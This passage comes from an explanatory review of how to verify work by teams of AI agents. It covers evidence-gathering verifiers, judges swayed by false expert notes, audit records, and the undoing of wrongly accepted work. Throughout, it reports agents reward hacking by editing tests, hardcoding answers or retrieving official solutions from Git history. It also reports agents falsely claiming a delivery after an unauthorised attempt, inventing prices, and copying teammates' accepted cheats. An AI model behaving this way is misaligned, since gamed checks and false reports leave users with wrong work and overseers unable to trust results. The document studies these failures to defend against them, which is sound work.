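| MultiHopRAG (questions about news) | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
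| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads (competition maths) | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

VeriMAP scored highest on all five, but it beat the single agent by only 0.4 points on the competition problems. The result depended on the planner. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, VeriMAP answered 64.6% of the news questions correctly, compared with 79.0% for the team with the generic verifier and 84.4% for Claude alone.

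The checks written by VeriMAP's planner helped most when they could be written as programs. On the harder programming tasks, the generic verifier accepted every wrong solution. VeriMAP's checks accepted wrong solutions in 23% of tasks, but they also rejected correct ones in 22%. On the competition problems, each method accepted more than 80% of wrong answers. The same planner writes both the instructions and the checks, so if it misunderstands the request, the worker can follow the instructions, pass the checks and still be wrong.

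### A second model

Using another model to check work takes little preparation because nobody has to write a test. Lu and colleagues studied how the choice of model affects such checks, using 37 open models from seven families and nine sets of problems with known answers. A model received a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about them, and judged whether the answer was correct. The answer came from the same model, another model in its family, or a model from a different family.

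Verifier gain was generally smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose written solutions were similar to their own, even across families. Coming from different companies is therefore only a rough sign that two models are independent.

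Training a model to reason made it better at verifying answers from other model families but reduced its gain from checking its own. The gain probably shrank because such models already check their work as they go, so a separate round of checking adds less. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Part of the advantage of cross-family checking may arise because the solvers a strong model checks in other families tend to be weaker than it is, which leaves more errors to filter out. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 72 billion parameters, and answered single questions instead of doing long tasks.

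Checking also helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than with factual questions. A model can check a completed Sudoku grid against the rules, but it usually can't check a fact it doesn't know.

A second model that sees only the worker's log relies on the worker's evidence, which may be why Advani's judges distinguished false successes from true ones only slightly better than chance.

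### An agent that gathers its own evidence

A verifier with tools can look for evidence that the worker did not offer. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe such a verifier, called Sauron. It takes the user's request, the agent's reply, the final state, the log and a list of criteria. In their example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. Sauron then works as follows:

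1. A small model groups criteria that probably depend on the same evidence.
2. An investigator looks up short passages of the log and the state. It finds an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data that the agent had retrieved.
3. A separate component returns to the source of each of the investigator's claims. Ordinary code compares exact values, and a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage judges the rest. If the component can't find the source, it rejects the claim.
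4. A final step accepts the investigator's verdict only if the confirmed claims support it, and saves those claims as a receipt. Any criterion still undecided when the budget runs out counts as unmet.

The researchers compared Sauron with four other verifiers on 100 runs of a personal assistant, for which people had judged 2,586 criteria. *F1* is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of criteria flagged as unmet that really were unmet, and R is the share of unmet criteria that the verifier flagged. A perfect score is 1. All the verifiers in the table used GPT-5.6 Sol.

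| Verifier | Can read the final state | Can read the log | F1 | Cost of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Yes | Yes | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Yes | No | 0.92 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Yes, by comparing snapshots | No | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | No | No | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | Yes | 0.52 | $235 |

Autorubric, which judges from the agent's reply alone, was cheap but much less accurate than the three best verifiers. Agent-as-a-Judge, designed mainly for coding tasks, did worst even though it could read both sources. A verifier with access to the evidence can therefore still fail by looking in the wrong place or drawing the wrong conclusion.

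In another test, the researchers inserted faults such as invented claims and shortcuts into runs. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the matching clean runs. The same group designed Sauron and both sets of tests, so an outside comparison would be useful.

### Confirmation bias in judges with tools

A judge can collect the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models the log of an agent's run and tools for inspecting the result. Each model judged every run with and without a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and found that it had failed or succeeded, whichever contradicted the model's own verdict.

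A false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had reached the new database and then failed the run anyway. In between 67% and 75% of the overturned verdicts from Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model likewise reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two open models more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. The note overturned the Claude models' verdicts slightly more often in runs where they had taken more steps to investigate.

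These rates describe the effect of a wrong note, not how often notes mislead judges in practice. Notes that claimed certainty and expertise had the largest effect, but even a remark from someone who admitted only skimming the run overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

In a team, an earlier reviewer's opinion or the worker's own claim of success could act as such a note. False notes of failure did more harm than false notes of success on four of the five task sets, but less harm on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. A note placed inside the log as if the agent had written it had roughly half the effect of one in the judge's instructions. It therefore seems wise to give a verifier the request and the evidence first, and to withhold other opinions until it has recorded its own verdict.

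Telling the judge to ignore earlier opinions is a weaker remedy. With Sonnet 4.6 and a one-line warning, notes overturned 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%, but true notes corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts instead of 30%. The lost corrections matter less than they seem to, because only about a third of them came from better investigation.

### Records that tie each claim to an action

Sauron's receipts show which evidence supports a verdict. Teams can keep similar records for the worker's own claims, so anyone can look up the action behind each one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) lists what someone must specify before such a check: the policy and its version, the scope of the claim, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. It also warns that agents often record their own approvals.

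Suppose a company claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log holds 200 emails and 200 approvals, and a digital signature shows that nobody has altered it. If the agent also sent an email without logging it, the log would look the same. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) credits Zhao and colleagues with showing that a record written only by the party under examination cannot prove that nothing is missing. The mail server's own count would help settle the matter. If it shows 201 emails, the claim is false. If the server keeps no count, the claim is undecidable, and the verifier should report that instead of passing the claim.

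*ClaimReceipt* (2026) makes omissions visible by specifying in advance which records should exist. If an expected run has no final record, the software reports the gap and doesn't count the missing evidence in the agent's favour. In a test on 1,392 old records, the software reproduced the result of a manual audit.

Few published research agents come with records of this kind. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

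### Human review of a sample

People can notice faults that nobody wrote a criterion for, but they can't read everything a large team produces. Reviewing a random sample gives an estimate of how much accepted work is wrong. If the share of wrong work is e, a sample of n items contains none of it with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

When 5% of accepted work is wrong, a reviewer who examines 50 items has an 8% chance of seeing no faults. Even finding no faults in 100 items is consistent with an error rate of 3%. Sampling is therefore better for testing whether the other checks work than for catching individual mistakes, so high-risk work needs its own review.

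Reviewers also disagree with each other. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), two people judged whether agents had earned their passes on benchmark tasks. They agreed on 34 of 39 runs, or 87%, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. Most of the runs fell into one category, so the reviewers would have agreed on about 83% by chance. The same reviewer was stricter in all five disagreements. Written criteria and a few shared practice cases would probably help reviewers judge more consistently.

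### Right results reached the wrong way

A query of the final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from training tasks that a coding agent had generated. An agent had to deliver audio clips through an authorised route and report the delivery accurately. In two runs, the agent first tried an unauthorised route, and the tool rejected the attempt.

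| Stage | Run with a truthful report | Run with a false report |
|---|---|---|
| After the refusal | The agent apologises for the error | The agent says that it has delivered the clips |
| Later | It gets permission and delivers them | It gets permission and delivers them |
| Reward | Full | Full |

The check read only the final state, so it gave the false report the same reward as the truthful one. Training on such a task would not discourage false reports, though the example doesn't show that it would increase them.

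Checking the log as well can close such gaps. Another task required an agent to archive certain files before deleting them. At first, an agent could also create an archive nobody had asked for and still pass. Huang and colleagues' system revised the check to compare the whole file system with the expected one and to allow only authorised actions. Checks can also be too strict. An early version of a booking task required the agent to ask the customer a clarifying question, but accepted the question only if it contained a question mark.

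In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often agents reach the right final state while breaking the rules. They used tau-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark in Advani's study. They counted a success as clean only if the agent followed company policy, described the policy and the customer's data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes, and answered every question.

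| Model and domain | Successes according to the benchmark | Clean successes | Share of successes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral succeeded more often than Kimi by the benchmark's count but had fewer clean successes. Mistral often invented prices or flight details. GPT-5 sometimes promised to take an action the customer had confirmed and then never did.

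GPT-5 judged which successes had broken the rules, including its own. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that it had flagged and confirmed 94% to 95% of them. They were less thorough in checking the successes it had cleared, so the true shares of rule-breaking successes could be higher. The measure also counts a small misstatement of policy the same as a forbidden change to a booking.

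### Agents that exploit the test

*Reward hacking* means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it, without doing what the user asked. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures it by changing tests so that they contradict the written task. For example, a task asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, but the test passes only if the function treats 7 as not prime. An honest solution must fail, so any solution that passes violates the task. An agent can cheat by adding a line that returns "false" whenever the input is 7.

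GPT-5 passed 76% of such tasks based on real software repairs, but only 2.9% of those based on short programming problems. The models had instructions to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Some edited the test files, while others wrote code that detected the test or made every comparison return true.

Several changes reduced cheating:

- **Clearer instructions.** On short problems where two tests contradicted each other, a loosely worded request led GPT-5 to cheat in 92% of cases, compared with 1% for the strictest wording. For o3, an older OpenAI model, the strictest wording still left 33%.
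- **Hidden tests.** Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only kept ordinary performance up but didn't stop agents from writing code for particular test cases.
- **A way to stop.** On repairs with contradictory tests, letting agents flag the task for a person cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

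Models that checked the logs for cheating detected 86% to 89% of it on the short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the more realistic software repairs.

These models are now old, and rates vary widely between tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero on tasks that could be solved without cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reuses the ImpossibleBench problems to study whether agents copy a teammate's accepted cheat.

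In a benchmark audit of newer models, Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing runs from five existing benchmarks. They counted a violation only if the log showed a way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the grade. The table compares models from the same company on tasks they had passed in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks.

| Model | Passed tasks with a violation |
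|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

Many agents had found the official solution in the project's Git history, which the benchmark's designers had left accessible. A model that stops cheating may fail the task and so drop out of the comparison. This explains little of the recent fall, since Fable 5 still had violations on 67% of the tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. But the researchers did not give all models the same access to the network or the Git history, so the figures don't isolate the models' own tendencies.

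Repairing a test takes more than blocking the route an agent used. In one case, agents could still reach the official solution by another route after the first repair. Luo and colleagues therefore replay the old exploit, run new agents on the repaired task, and audit any new passes. They also check that an honest solution can still pass.

### What the checks cost and where they fit

Somebody has to write a test or query, but each run afterwards costs very little. Sauron cost about $3 per assistant run and Autorubric about 76 cents. VeriMAP usually cost more than a single agent, but only by about a tenth of a cent per task, because a cheap model did most of the work. Human review takes the most time per item, and a formal proof can take much longer to write than to check.

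It therefore seems better to start with the check that uses fewer resources. In the earlier example with f = 0.1, the first verifier passes 27 of every 100 attempts. A second verifier that uses more resources and has independent errors then has to examine only those 27, and 96% of what it accepts is right.

The choice also depends on what could go wrong:

- **Changes to a database, file system or live service.** A direct query suits these best, with a check of the log where the rules limit how the agent may act.
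- **Software.** Tests that the worker cannot see or edit are a good basis. Someone should run them on the combined program after all agents have finished.
- **Mathematics and critical code.** A proof checker is the strongest option if a person can read the formal statement and confirm that it says what the user meant.
- **Long jobs with many handovers.** Criteria fixed in advance can catch errors before other agents build on them, especially if the criteria can be programs.
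- **Reports, research and other open-ended work.** An evidence-gathering verifier from a different model family can check individual claims, and people can review a sample to find out how often it errs.
- **Payments, deletions and other irreversible acts.** Two checks with different evidence are worth the delay, and a person should approve the act if a mistake would be serious.

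## How a wrong acceptance spreads through a team

When someone accepts a piece of work, other agents build on it. They may also read the acceptance as a sign of what the team allows. A wrong acceptance can therefore put errors into honest agents' work and lead other agents to cheat.

### Honest work built on a bad result

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) includes a task in which an agent must write a function that identifies leap years, but one of the tests wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. Suppose agent A adds a special case for 1900 so that the test passes, and three other agents then use the function in software for an archive of birth records.

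| Agent | Accepted work | Why its check passes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A leap-year function | The test contains the same mistake | 1900 has an extra day |
| B | A function that counts the days between two dates, using A's | The tests cover only recent dates | Periods that span the end of February 1900 are a day too long |
| C | Each person's age in days, using B's function | The check compares C's figures with B's function | Many people born before March 1900 are a day too old |
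| D | Letters that tell families these ages | The letters match C's figures | The letters are wrong, and nobody can unsend them |

Only A broke a rule. The other checks missed the error because they either relied on earlier work being correct or never tested the affected dates. Comparing a few of C's ages with an ordinary calendar program would have exposed it.

Long chains of accepted work are risky even when no agent cheats. If each of four accepted pieces has an independent 5% chance of adding an error, the chance that the final result has no errors is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

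### Vaid's experiments with a shared record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid tested whether an accepted cheat leads other agents to cheat too. Vaid ran 17 experiments, fixing their designs and main analyses in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem from ImpossibleBench with one faulty test that only a cheat could pass, and was told not to cheat. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file of their teammates' submitted code. Software usually marked this code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't, so cheats were accepted and honest solutions were rejected.

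| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A live teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A planted cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. In the live teams, some problems may also have been easier to cheat on, which would exaggerate the gap between 4% and 94%. The planted records avoid this problem. In one of these experiments, a single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

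Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In the first round of the live teams, when the record was still empty, 33% did. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence included, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

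Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. The AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. This experiment had no comparison group with an empty record, so it doesn't show how many of the 59 would have cheated anyway. The audit notice also mentioned a penalty for the cheat's author, which may explain part of the fall from 96% to 68%.

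News of a penalty can change behaviour in other settings. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), agents chose suppliers under an environmental rule. Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when the agents learned that another company had been fined. News that another company had escaped an audit clearly lowered compliance in only two of the twelve models.

Some of the cheating in Vaid's experiments carried over to new work. On a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap was smaller, with rates of 39% and 32%.

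Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

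Warnings reduced cheating much more when the cheat had not yet been accepted. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one. In another experiment with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. An honest agent's note in the record itself had almost no effect.

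About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The rates therefore don't measure how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work, where an honest solution can usually pass.

### Permission or a working method

An accepted cheat may spread because other agents infer that cheating is allowed, or because they learn from it how to pass the test. There is evidence for both explanations.

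Agents copied the same cheat more often when the record marked it accepted than when the record marked it rejected or gave no label. A sentence saying that a cheat had been accepted also increased cheating when there was no code to copy. Some agents cited earlier acceptances in their reasoning, though such explanations may leave out the real cause. Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (being told that cheating was allowed), an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35, but the margins of error overlapped.

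Ozer and colleagues found that agents can also adopt a teammate's justification. In their experiment, a scripted teammate wrote in the chat that it had hardcoded the expected value and that everyone did so. Of the agents that then cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal, often as the team's norm, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent.

Other results favour the method explanation. Among agents working alone, an anonymous snippet with a working cheat raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the snippet to an accepted teammate made no further difference. In a team experiment with neither labels nor the sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. In a separate experiment with both, 81 of 84 did. Much of the effect remained without any official approval. But agents who saw an unlabelled cheat still learned what a teammate was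 willing to do, so the 54 cases don't isolate the effect of learning the method.

### Which models copy

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's tests. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in the study by Ozer and colleagues, although more than 90% of the Claude agents read the teammate's message.

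That study covered 420 teams and seven models. The teammate's admission raised cheating only from 62.9% to 66.2% overall, partly because several models always or never cheated. DeepSeek V4 Pro was easier to influence, cheating in 78.3% of cases with a silent teammate, 98.3% after the admission, and 45.0% when the teammate had instead reported its faulty test honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and never read the message, so its results are not evidence for or against copying. Cheating did not clearly spread between the real agents, but they rarely posted anything.

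Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a different ranking of models. They trained small open models in a way that led the models to cheat, then gave the models' passing submissions to other agents as examples. One cheat added a configuration file that made failed tests count as passed, and the other ended the test run early with a success signal. The table shows how often each model copied the cheat after seeing ten submissions.

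| Model | Configuration file | Early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

In Vaid's tests, by contrast, every OpenAI model copied and the one Claude model did not. The two studies used different cheats and different versions of each company's models. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file spread more easily because it looks like ordinary test equipment. Feedback also mattered, as GPT-5.5 cheated in about 25% of the cases where it failed at first and tried again with the test output. Which company made a model therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will copy, so a team should test its own models on its own kind of work.

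Hu and colleagues also studied chains in which each agent learned from the passing work of the one before. Let x be the share of cheats in that work, and suppose each agent reads k submissions. If x is small, an agent sees one cheat with probability of about kx. If it copies that cheat with probability θ and would otherwise pass honestly with probability u, the share of cheats at the next step is about Rx, where

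R = kθ / u.

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is about 0.6 when honest work passes 80% of the time, so cheating dies out. When honest work passes only 30% of the time, R is about 1.7 and cheating grows. On hard tasks, cheating grew along some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents even after the original cheater had left, as comments justifying the cheat became more common and more persuasive.

A team can favour a cheat even if no other agent copies it. Several orchestrators gave more work to the cheating agent than to an honest version of it. Most verifiers also accepted more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the flawed test. When agents combined several candidate solutions, cheats usually survived only if no honest candidate had passed.

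### Withdrawing an acceptance

If someone discovers the special case for 1900 after agent D has sent the letters, the team must correct A's function and also find everything derived from it, undo what it can, and tell the agents that have already used the results.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, propose a way to find and repair derived work once someone has identified a faulty memory:

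1. The software uses recorded provenance to link each memory, claim, action and answer to whatever it relied on.
2. It follows these links forward from the faulty memory.
3. It keeps any result that also has support from outside the affected part.
4. It deletes the faulty memory and takes unsupported memories derived from it out of use.
5. It reruns only the affected steps that the final answer needs.

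In 150 constructed cases, this method corrected the answer in 85.3%, compared with 77.3% for repairs chosen by a language model. But the error returned later in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the model's repairs, because the method recomputed less. Its test for outside support is also lenient, since a plan that sets a destination and a budget passes if a sound source supports only the destination.

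To undo actions, a team can use a *saga*, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced for databases in 1987. A saga pairs each step Tᵢ with a compensating step Cᵢ that reverses its effect. If step Tⱼ fails, the software runs

Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to agents that book a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel has no rooms, the software cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order. The agents then use a record of which bookings depend on each other to replan only the affected part. CoAgent's undo, which the software prepares before each write, works similarly.

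A saga normally responds to a failed step, but a wrong acceptance may be discovered long after every step seemed to succeed. The software must therefore keep the compensating steps, and they must still work. A hotel booking, for example, may be past its cancellation deadline. Chang and Geng tested a few planning problems, such as rescheduling a family dinner after a flight delay, but not the withdrawal of accepted work. Some actions have no inverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always roll back an agent's context by cutting off the later text, but can only partly roll back changes to the outside world. For example, D can send a second letter, but the family will already have read the first.

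Marking a result as withdrawn may not stop agents from using it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an outdated policy and its replacement. None enforced the withdrawal in every case. Two returned both policies with the outdated one ranked first, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents received the text of each policy but not its status. Software should therefore check whether a record is still valid each time an agent reads it. The team can keep the old record for audits because, as *PACMI* (2026) notes, it remains the right answer to a question about the past.

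Agents that have already read the result need a precise notice. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority, or otherwise the one with the highest score. They then withdrew the priority. The models chose correctly in 93.1% of cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of cases where it should stay the same because that candidate also had the highest score. Asking the models to reconsider the remaining evidence helped only a little. The models were fairly small, but the findings suggest that a notice should list which conclusions no longer hold and which still do. In the archive, for example, the notice should say that the ages of people born after February 1900 are still right.

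### What should enter the shared record

These results support keeping unchecked and rejected work where other workers can't read it, such as in a separate audit log. Agents given an empty record and no sentence about acceptance rarely cheated, while most agents that saw a planted cheat copied it, even though it was marked as rejected. However, Vaid did not test removing a rejected cheat from the record, and an agent that had already read the cheat could still copy it after it was removed.

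Vaid also recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. This follows from the danger of accepting a cheat, but none of the 17 experiments tested it. There is more direct evidence for giving honest agents a chance to send warnings before acceptance, and for starting new tasks in a fresh context. Hu and colleagues' results also support hiding the first test's verdict from a second verifier.

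Withdrawal is the least tested part. *Always-On Agents*, a survey published in June 2026, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agent memory, and none of the works reported how well recovery worked. Wang and colleagues have since measured recovery from faulty memories, but not from accepted work that a whole team has built on. To test this directly, researchers could let agents build on an accepted cheat, withdraw it, and then count the errors that remain and the agents that cheat on their next task.
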